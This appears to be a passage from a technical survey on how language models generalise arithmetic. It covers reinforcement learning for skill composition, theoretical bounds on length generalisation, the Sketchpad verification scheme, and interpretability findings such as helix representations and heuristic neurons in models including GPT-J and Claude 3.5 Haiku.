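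Zhao and colleagues explain this by correlations in the training data. If one of the four numbers is in the 900s, the total is likely to be large, so that number's first digit helps predict the first digit of the answer. Its units digit alone doesn't help predict the last digit of the answer, because the other three units digits could be anything. It does help once the model can tell how much the units column carries. For example, if one units digit is 7 and nothing is carried, the answer must end in 7, 8 or 9. The model can therefore learn each column from simple correlations once it has learned the column to its left.

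To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of every answer with a random one. The model then also failed to learn the other digits. After 400,000 training steps, it still got most of them wrong about 90% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The correct thousands digit therefore helped it learn the rest. Larger models, including a pretrained one with a billion parameters, learned the digits in the same order, as did models trained with two kinds of scratchpad.

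A network could begin with rough estimates and still finish with an exact procedure, so the order of learning doesn't tell us what the model has learned by the end. A second task, sorting four numbers, gives more direct evidence that parts fit together badly. The model sometimes mixed the numbers' digits, which could turn 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. It made such errors in 6.63% of tests where the hundreds and units digits suggested opposite orders, and in 3.61% where they agreed. The model seems to have learned to sort each column of digits partly independently of the others.

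Zhao and colleagues also lengthened 50 word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, by adding up to six more amounts to the final sum. All ten open models they tested did worse as the sums got longer. A common mistake was to leave out an amount or count it twice, although each extra addition is no harder than the one before.

### Practising skills separately

Most of these models learned by imitating given answers or solutions. Current language models usually also go through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require examples of how to combine the steps. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

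Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used this method to test three kinds of generalisation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

- **Exploratory** generalisation applies a familiar method to a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on eight-sided ones.
- **Compositional** generalisation combines two skills that the model has practised separately. For example, a model trained to find common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials has to find a common factor of two polynomials.
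- **Transformative** generalisation requires a new method because the familiar one fails or takes far too long.

For the exploratory tests, the model trained on the two easiest levels of each task. Its accuracy on harder problems rose by 53 percentage points in logic puzzles but only 8 in geometry. When the model had to find the largest common factor of two numbers, its accuracy on the third level rose from 6% to 10%. On the fifth level it stayed at 3%, even after the model trained on the first four.

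The compositional tests were harder. Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills to over 69%, but usually made little difference on problems that needed both. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a similar one reduced the gain. On the transformative tests, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The untrained model scored 70% on one of these tests, which involved matrices, and training lowered that score by 30 points.

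Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning fits a model too closely to the patterns of each separate skill. Another possibility is that the model didn't learn to combine the skills because no training problem required it to.

### Practising short combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 small operations on text, such as removing repeated neighbouring letters or putting letters in alphabetical order. The operations had meaningless names such as func_16, so it couldn't guess what they did. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, either on single operations or on pairs, with the result of one operation fed into the other. The tests combined operations that had not appeared in the training pairs.

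| Second stage of training | Two operations | Three operations | Four operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | Below 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% | 15% |

The model trained on single operations got about 90% of them right, so an inability to do them doesn't explain its low scores on combinations. In over half of its answers to problems with three operations, it didn't combine the operations at all and instead, for example, carried out only one of the three. This error disappeared after reinforcement learning on pairs. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in a single operation, the opposite of the pattern in Charton and Narayanan's networks.

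Yuan and colleagues argue that their result explains the poor compositional scores in OMEGA, where training never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practising skills separately may not be enough for tasks that combine them, and that practising combinations improves the separate skills too.

The benefit of short combinations extends to ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. The comparison models trained on the same kind of problems without links.

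Some arrangements are harder than others, even with the same number of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and used arrangements of operations they had not seen before. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. Even late in training, they struggled with expressions like a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the operations are on the right. A model that writes this expression from left to right has to choose a before it has worked out the rest.

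### Which skills have to be there first?

Yuan and colleagues also used Countdown to test whether practice in combining text operations carries over to arithmetic. It carried over only for a model that had already learned the basic arithmetic skills for Countdown. That model's accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, although its reinforcement learning included no arithmetic. A model that had learned to combine text operations but lacked the Countdown skills failed completely.

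Whether a model can use a skill can depend even on how a problem is worded. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on word problems that share the same mathematical structure but tell different stories, about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The models practised problems with up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but in the other kind they saw only two-operation problems, and few of them. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of story equally at every level of difficulty.

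The models didn't learn to solve the second story's problems when it made up 0.1% of the earlier training data or less, but at 1% they could solve even those with 20 operations. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model sometimes finds by itself, and a model without any experience of the second story rarely produced a correct solution.

This limits what "familiar concept" can mean. The models could do the arithmetic and had been trained on long chains of it, but could not apply either skill in a kind of story they had hardly seen. Once they had seen simple examples of such stories, they could solve harder ones without demonstrations.

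### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues found that it did on easy problems. On problems with five operations, however, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

Zhang and colleagues report a similar divide. They first trained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then made the models more likely to solve such problems on the first attempt, but no more likely to solve them within 128 attempts. The original models almost always failed on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning brought real gains on these if the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which were hard for the models but not out of reach. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional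 Reasoning Strategies* likewise finds that a model trained on chains of symbol replacements could solve new problems that the original model rarely solved, even when the original had far more attempts.

Other experiments suggest a narrower role. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on chains of two to five additions and multiplications. The model had to calculate the result in half of the problems and work out the starting number from the result in the other half. One version learned only to work forwards through the chain, another only to work backwards, and a third was trained on both methods but hadn't learned when to use each.

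All three then went through reinforcement learning on chains of six to nine steps. The version with both methods learned to choose the right one and solved at least 95% of the problems. The others levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and neither learned the missing method. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports experiments with short programs in which models learned to combine operations during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not enable deeper combinations. A handful of fine-tuning examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples that shortcuts could solve did not help.

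These results conflict on how far reinforcement learning can extend a chain, but they agree that it has to start from something the model can already do. Even in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Llama solved 5% of problems with three operations before it was trained on any pairs. It had also been trained on a lot of computer code, in which one function often takes the result of another, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to apply that familiar idea to new operations. The experiments that train models from scratch avoid this uncertainty, but their models had already been trained on shorter chains of steps.

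### Familiar operations under altered rules

Changing one rule of a familiar procedure also makes a new combination. In base 9, column addition works as usual except that a column carries when its total reaches nine, so 7 + 8 is written 16. GPT-3.5 could add, but without fine-tuning it got most of Hu and colleagues' base-9 sums wrong. A model can therefore handle a concept well and still be unable to change one part of it on request.

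Some altered rules are easier. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, their word problems with remainders after division by 5, along with five solved examples. It solved 29 of 30 problems with two operations and all 30 with three, but only 15 of 30 with eleven. A model that always answered 0 would have been right about a third of the time. GPT-4o could evidently handle the unusual arithmetic, but it failed more often when there were many steps. Remainders may be easier than base 9 because a model can calculate as usual and adjust the result at the end, whereas base 9 changes the carry in every column.

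Krishnamurthy and colleagues' chains also had an altered rule. Numbers were remainders after division by 11, and they had new names in each problem, so 7 might be called e10 and 3 e2. The model learned to translate the names into ordinary digits, calculate, and translate the answer back. This turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one with two extra steps. But the model learned the translation from 2,048 worked solutions, so its success doesn't show that it would have found this approach by itself.

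## What theory says can be learned from finite examples

Infinitely many rules like Kripke's quus fit any finite set of sums, and in the length experiments the rule a network learned often depended on chance. Theorists have tried to work out which rules transformers tend to learn, how long the training examples must be to exclude the wrong ones, and whether any test can confirm that a network has learned the right one.

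### When finitely many examples are enough

A finite set of examples can identify a rule if we know in advance how complex the rule is. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, illustrate this with finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. If the right rule needs at most c states, the correct answers for all inputs of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify it.

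An automaton that checks column additions needs three states. As it reads the columns from right to left, it only has to remember whether the last column carried nothing, whether it carried a 1, or whether there has been a mistake. A learner that knew three states were enough could identify the rule from all possible sums of up to four columns.

Without such a limit, no test length is enough to rule out every wrong rule. But a wrong rule has to be more complex to pass longer tests. By the same formula, an automaton that agrees with addition on all sums of up to 100 columns but fails on some longer sum needs at least 52 states. Success on long sums is therefore good evidence that a learner has learned addition, if it tends towards simple rules.

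Chen and colleagues build on a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold. A learner that tries possible rules from the simplest to the most complex, and keeps the first that fits all its examples, will eventually settle on the right rule as the examples get longer. Gold's result doesn't give the length at which this happens. The result also covers many tasks on which transformers fail in practice, possibly because a rule that is simple in general can be awkward for a transformer.

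### Programs that suit a transformer

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) measure simplicity with RASP-L, a programming language in which each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. The language has no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two token positions or move one position forward or back, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of a sequence.

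One working hypothesis is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. If so, it should generalise to longer inputs when a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes the solution, and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on longer inputs.

In a counting task, for example, the model is given 2 and 5 and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can do this by starting with the first number, adding one each time and stopping at the second. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly up to length 150. When all training sequences had the same length, they didn't generalise at all, presumably because a program that stops after a fixed number of outputs also fitted the data.

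Ordinary addition has no such simple program, partly because lining up the digits requires arithmetic on their positions. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits with place markers and reversed answers got 50-digit sums right, even when a carry ran through the whole number. Networks given only the markers failed on such sums until the researchers added many long chains of carries to the training data. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a program that follows only short chains no longer fitted the data.

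The hypothesis also predicts when worked steps will help. To decide whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, a network would have to loop through the string. Writing down a running result turns the loop into many single steps, and networks that did this began to generalise. But finding the most common symbol in a string already has a short program, and adding worked steps that had no short program of their own lowered accuracy.

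These results are correlations across a handful of tasks, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the networks contain such programs. But *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that having a short program doesn't make a task easy to learn, because large transformers with random starting parameters probably mix many computations chaotically.

### A guarantee for an idealised learner

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no short program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses C-RASP, a precisely defined language. A C-RASP program can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". It can use positions only through periodic and local conditions. Periodic conditions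 repeat at a fixed interval, such as every second token. Local conditions depend on the distance between two tokens and apply only up to a fixed distance, for example when one token comes directly before another.

Huang and colleagues also define an idealised learner. For each length n, it selects from all transformers that accept inputs of up to n tokens and are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It chooses one that is as simple as possible, or nearly so, with few layers and attention heads, low numerical precision, small parameters and little attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some threshold N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the maximum training length.

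The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, however long the inputs become. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner then discards it, so eventually only correct ones remain.

This guarantee covers deciding whether a string contains more a's than b's, since a program can count both and compare, but it does not cover adding two numbers in the ordinary format. Suppose one person sees only the first number and another sees only the second. If a transformer that used positions only in the two permitted ways could add the numbers, the first person could tell the second everything needed for the answer in a message whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of digits. But the sum depends on every digit of the first number, so the message's length has to grow in proportion to the number of digits. Such a transformer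 therefore cannot add arbitrarily long numbers.

Whether a language has a C-RASP program predicted experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 simple formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule) and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The networks generalised to the longer strings in the 13 languages with programs, but not in the other four.

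The theorem shows only that the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary addition, not that addition is impossible to learn. It also applies only to networks with absolute position encodings or none. With the running totals and double position numbers used by Cho and colleagues, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads can add lists of numbers. The number of digits and entries can both grow exponentially with the size of the network's token representations. Their proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

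### How long must the examples be?

Huang and colleagues give no value for N₀. Izzo, Nichani and Lee derived the first estimates of this kind, for transformers with one and two layers, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). Their proofs replace a long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect on the network. For instance, if a network responds only to the proportion of each token, five tokens with three a's can stand in for a million tokens that are 60% a's. Two networks that agree on all short inputs must therefore nearly agree on long ones.

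For one layer, the sufficient example length is at most proportional to L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε², or to a separate term for rounding if that is larger. L measures the size of the parameters, Δ is the period of the position signals, S is the number of different tokens, τ is the reach of local conditions and ε is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error quadruples the first term, and doubling the number of tokens multiplies it by 64. Because the result is an upper limit, much shorter examples may be enough.

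*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program in general, even for programs with only two layers. The proof turns equations in whole numbers, such as x × y = z, into C-RASP programs. Each program accepts only strings whose symbol counts solve its equation, and it accepts at least one string for every solution. If we could calculate a sufficient length, we could test the program on every string up to that length to find out whether it ever accepts one, and so whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have already proved, in answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

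For transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention, one can calculate a sufficient length for the training examples, but it may be exponential in the size of the network. For example, a one-layer network with 16-bit precision could accept only strings with at least 65,536 a's, so no shorter string can distinguish it from a network that rejects everything.

| Kind of rule | Length of examples that is enough | Source |
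|---|---|---|
| Automaton with c states | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP with constants up to T | On the order of T² | Chen and colleagues |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | No computable limit | Yang and colleagues |
| Transformer with fixed precision | Exponential in its size | Yang and colleagues |

Chen and colleagues give a formula for some two-layer programs, but those programs can't express conditions such as "at most four more a's than b's". All these results also assume that the learner sees every possible input up to the given length, which is infeasible for long numbers.

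Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, drop that assumption and ask how the number and length of the examples trade off. Their networks have fixed precision and no position encoding. Some differences between a right and a wrong rule appear only after a string has passed through a chain of up to C stages, where C depends on the size of the networks. If the training strings are shorter than C, there is no guarantee, however many strings are used. For N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, the error on longer strings is at most a constant divided by N × a, where a is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with a 1 in s chance of success.

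With ten symbols and a chain of five stages, about one in 100,000 random strings of length 5 passes through the whole chain. At length 50, more than half do, so making the strings ten times longer reduces the number of strings needed at least 50,000-fold. Henry and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ordinary transformers on tasks such as checking whether all 15 symbols of an alphabet had appeared. The result also fits the earlier multiplication experiment, in which 50 long products did what thousands of short ones could not. But the constants in the formula are far too large to give a realistic training length for any actual model.

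### Symbols that never appeared in training

A number can also be new because it contains an unfamiliar symbol. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) studies this with template tasks, in which the answer depends only on the pattern of symbols. In one task, AA and BB count as "same", while AB and BC count as "different". In another, the model must answer dog when given the command print("dog"). The test symbols do not appear in training, so a model that has only memorised its training examples will fail.

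The theory therefore requires that the answer stay right when each symbol is replaced throughout by another. Copying a number or checking whether two numbers are equal meets this condition, but adding 7 and 8 doesn't, because the answer depends on what the digits stand for. This is why the networks trained without a digit had to guess its value. Even a task that meets the condition may need many templates. Finding the more common of two symbols takes 4 templates for strings of length 3 and over a million for length 21.

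C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C\*-RASP, whose guarantee can also cover a growing vocabulary. Like Huang and colleagues' theorem, this guarantee applies only to an idealised learner and gives no specific training length.

### Checking every step instead of every sum

Mohsenvand avoids the need for ever longer tests by limiting what the model can read at each step. The Sketchpad system uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads images as well as text, to calculate on a digital version of squared paper. An ordinary computer program, the runtime, shows the model only the name of the operation and three cells at a time, such as two digits and a carry. The model returns the result, and the runtime writes it on the sheet and moves on. The name and the three cells make up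 a view, and the model's output depends only on this view. Sketchpad's procedures have 2,446 possible views in total, including the 242 for addition.

Mohsenvand's first theorem is that the model carries out a procedure correctly at every step, for numbers of any length, if and only if it gives the right output for every view that can occur in a correct calculation.

The "if" part follows step by step. The model's sheet starts out the same as the sheet in the correct calculation. If the two sheets match before a step, the model is given a view that it handles correctly, so they also match after the step. For the "only if" part, suppose the model is wrong on some view that occurs in a correct calculation. When it reaches that view, it writes something wrong and the sheets differ, assuming that different outputs always leave different sheets.

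The model passed all 2,446 views, every one of which had been in its training, in a check that took 3.5 minutes on a laptop. The original Qwen model got only 12 right. Sketchpad can therefore add numbers it has never seen, but none of the unit steps are new to it. Training on the concept with different numbers is clearly enough here, because those numbers contained every step.

### Why no finite test is enough for chain of thought

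A model that reasons in text can usually read all its earlier steps. Mohsenvand's second theorem shows that, for such a model, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length. For any finite set, there is a model that passes every test and gets every step right in isolation, but goes wrong in a longer calculation.

The proof builds such a model for a simple task. The task has two states, u and v, and an event that never changes the state, so the right answer starting from u is always u. The model looks up the last state and gives it a score of R. It also has one attention head, which adds 4Rk/(E + n) to the score of v, where k is the number of events so far and n is the number of tokens after the first. The constant E is 3M + 5, where M is the length of the longest test.

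If the longest test has 100 tokens, E is 305, and the extra score for v stays below R in every test. In a longer calculation, the extra score keeps growing and exceeds R at step 152. From then on, the model always outputs v instead of u. If the same model's input contains only a fixed prompt followed by the current state and event, k and n don't grow, and the model is correct at every length.

This is a special case of Edward Moore's 1956 result that no finite experiment can identify a machine if its number of states has no known limit. Such a machine might count its steps and change its behaviour only after the experiment ends. Chen and colleagues' formula for automata is consistent with this because it assumes a known limit.

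Correct answers on many new numbers are therefore evidence that a model has learned a general procedure, but they aren't proof unless the model's steps are built to be local, as in Sketchpad. If a model gets 1,000 random 20-digit sums right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such sums is below about 0.3%, but we can't conclude anything certain about 200-digit sums. The theorem shows that a real model's answers alone can't rule out a flaw like the one in the proof, though it doesn't suggest that real models have such a flaw.

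Information about a model's internals could show that it is right at every length. Mohsenvand also proves that a model that reads its earlier steps is right at every length if two conditions hold. The earlier text must never change any token's score by more than some amount τ, and the right token's score without that text must exceed every other token's by more than 2τ at every step. Nobody has shown that these conditions hold for a large language model's chain of thought.

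### What the surrounding program has to get right

Sketchpad's proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A third theorem handles rounding in the same way, by showing that a lead of more than 2τ survives any change of up to τ in each score. The smallest lead in the laptop check was 3.02, so Sketchpad tolerates any change below 1.51 in each score. Processing several views at once changed scores by at most 1.09 in Mohsenvand's tests. Stronger compression can change scores more, and in an earlier version, storing the model's parameters in 4 bits turned one lead of 9.4 into a deficit of 8.9.

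A fourth theorem covers longer problems, such as solving an equation, that combine several procedures. If each procedure is correct, a wrong final answer can come only from choosing the wrong procedure, giving it the wrong numbers or combining the results wrongly. The check of the 2,446 views doesn't cover any of these errors. A version of the model trained for conversation set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems.

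The guarantee also assumes that the written procedure is correct, and that the runtime lays out the numbers correctly and never presents a view outside the table. Mohsenvand verified the theorems with the proof checker Lean, but the Lean proofs don't show that Sketchpad's actual layouts meet these assumptions. The runtime does check each view as it comes up, and none fell outside the table in any experiment.

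When adding numbers, the runtime lines up the digits and moves from column to column, while the model works out each column and signals when to stop. In multiplication, the model also decides which operation comes next. In division, the runtime controls the main loop. The theorems therefore apply to the model and the runtime together, and the runtime supplies much of the control structure that transformers struggle to learn from short sums.

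## What networks compute when they add and multiply

Researchers can't tell which rule a network follows from its correct answers alone, so they also examine its internal computations. Most of this work studies answers given in one pass, without worked steps.

### Reading, removing and swapping activations

Activations are the numbers a transformer computes for each token. Each layer has attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which produces one number.

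Probing means training a simple classifier to read a particular fact from a network's activations. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) probed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 32-layer model, as it added numbers. By layer 19, the probes could tell almost perfectly whether a column produced a carry, but they could not reliably read the answer's individual digits until about layer 28. A probe shows only that information is present, and the network may never use it.

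Researchers can test whether a network uses a particular part by switching it off, for example by setting its output to zero, and seeing whether accuracy falls. In activation patching, they copy activations from one problem into another. Suppose they replace a model's activations for the first number in 12 + 48 with those from 47 + 48. If the answer moves from 60 towards 95, the rest of the calculation depends on those activations.

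### Adding numbers as angles

The most complete account of how a network does arithmetic comes from a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually got nearly all the others right.

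Its method is easiest to see on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

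The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on a 12-hour clock its neighbour 3 scores 0.87. To separate neighbouring answers more clearly, the network uses five clocks at once. A step of one moves their hands by about 45°, 112°, 131°, 134° and 166°. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

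Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed formulas of this kind, and replacing their outputs with the formulas left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. They also found that the mechanism formed gradually, before the late jump in accuracy on new pairs known as grokking.

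According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition by using discrete logarithms. A number's discrete logarithm is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. For example, with remainders after division by 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. The number 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, so to multiply them we add the exponents and get the ninth power. This is the same as the third power, 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Earlier analyses missed this pattern because they looked for waves that suit addition.

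These methods are rules that work for pairs the network has never seen, but networks don't always learn them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. When Hu and colleagues left a square block of the addition table out of the training data for modular addition, all five networks failed on the missing pairs. A network that only added angles would not have failed there, because it would have learned the angle for each number from other pairs.

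The task also uses only 113 numbers, each a single token that occurs in training, so it cannot test whether a network generalises to longer numbers.

### Rough size and remainders

Ordinary sums don't wrap round, so a single small circle isn't enough to represent them. On a circle of ten, 8, 18 and 108 all have the same position. Language models seem to distinguish such numbers by combining remainders with an estimate of size.

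In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sums of numbers up to 260. The model got 99.74% of new sums right. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to 108, while others raised the scores of even numbers or numbers ending in 8. Together, these effects picked out 108, because no other number close to it ends in 8.

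The researchers also read off the answer the model would have given if it had stopped at an earlier layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was often within 10 of the right one but rarely exact. The MLPs mainly supplied the answer's rough size, and attention mainly supplied the remainders.

This method depended on pretraining. The same network trained from scratch on the sums learned only the size estimate and was less accurate. It reached perfect accuracy on new sums when it started with the pretrained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. To solve new sums, a model therefore needs, among other things, a useful representation of each number, which GPT-2-XL had already learned from web text.

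Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the way models represent numbers as a helix. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B), none of them fine-tuned on arithmetic. The helix has a straight part, which grows with the number, and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 47 has the same position as 7 and 17. On the circle with period 100, it is almost halfway round.

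To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark swapped in activations rebuilt from only these nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they swapped in the full activations.

In GPT-J, attention first copies the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers believe the middle step uses the same trigonometry as Nanda and colleagues' network, but they couldn't isolate that calculation.

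A model could add numbers using a straight line instead of a helix, but only if the line were extremely precise. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers and added positions along it, they got fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. The helix's circles let a model find the exact answer even though its estimate of size is imprecise.

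### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found less order when they looked at single neurons. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of its answers for each of the four basic operations.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. In 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The model outputs 158 because many neurons each raise its score a little, not because any one neuron computes the answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could sort 91% of the important neurons into heuristic types.

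Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit their pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Switching off the neurons that matched a particular problem lowered accuracy more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

Problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons promoted the right answer slightly less, so the models' mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. Pythia's heuristics built up steadily during training. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that these heuristics replaced an earlier method or gave way to a more exact one.

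The helix and the bag of heuristics are partly two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that reads the circle of ten fires for every sum with a certain last digit, and someone who looked only at that neuron would call it a heuristic. The two accounts differ on whether a single calculation connects the neurons. The evidence for a single calculation is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that Llama may use other methods as well. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic by eye and could have missed a pattern that only shows across many neurons.

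Both accounts explain how a model can add two numbers that never occurred together in training. The model has a separate helix for each number, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 responds to any pair whose result is in that range. Neither account requires the network to carry a 1.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret and traced how these parts influenced one another.

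When the model adds 36 and 59, one path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and gets roughly 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The rough estimate can be off by up to four without affecting the answer.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had probably learned to describe addition this way from human explanations, but it had to find its own way of adding in one pass. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it has learned a procedure.

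The part of the model that handles a 6 and a 9 was also active outside sums, for example in citation lists where a journal's year follows from its volume number. This suggests that the model learned a step it can reuse with different numbers and in different kinds of text. But the tracing relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

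### What wrong answers reveal about carrying

If a model gets the last digit right but misjudges the size, its answer should be off by 10. Over 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too high or too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common when the units digits produced a carry. This suggests that they don't come from forgetting to carry in column addition, which would make an answer 10 too low.

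Models that write one digit at a time, from left to right, must account for carries before they write the first digit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that these models use only the next column to predict a carry. This is enough for 147 + 293, where the tens digits add up to 13 and there must be a carry into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that uses only the tens column can't reliably get the hundreds digit right.

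Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and such a model has to guess only when the total is 9. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predict that it gets the first digit right (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4% of the time. Gemma-7B got it right 97.1% of the time and Mistral-7B 94.6%. With one solved example in the prompt, they scored 98.0% and 97.5%.

The match is less exact than it looks, because the totals aren't equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the rule predicts about 95% accuracy for random digits. Gemma did better than that, so its calculation may draw on slightly more than one column.

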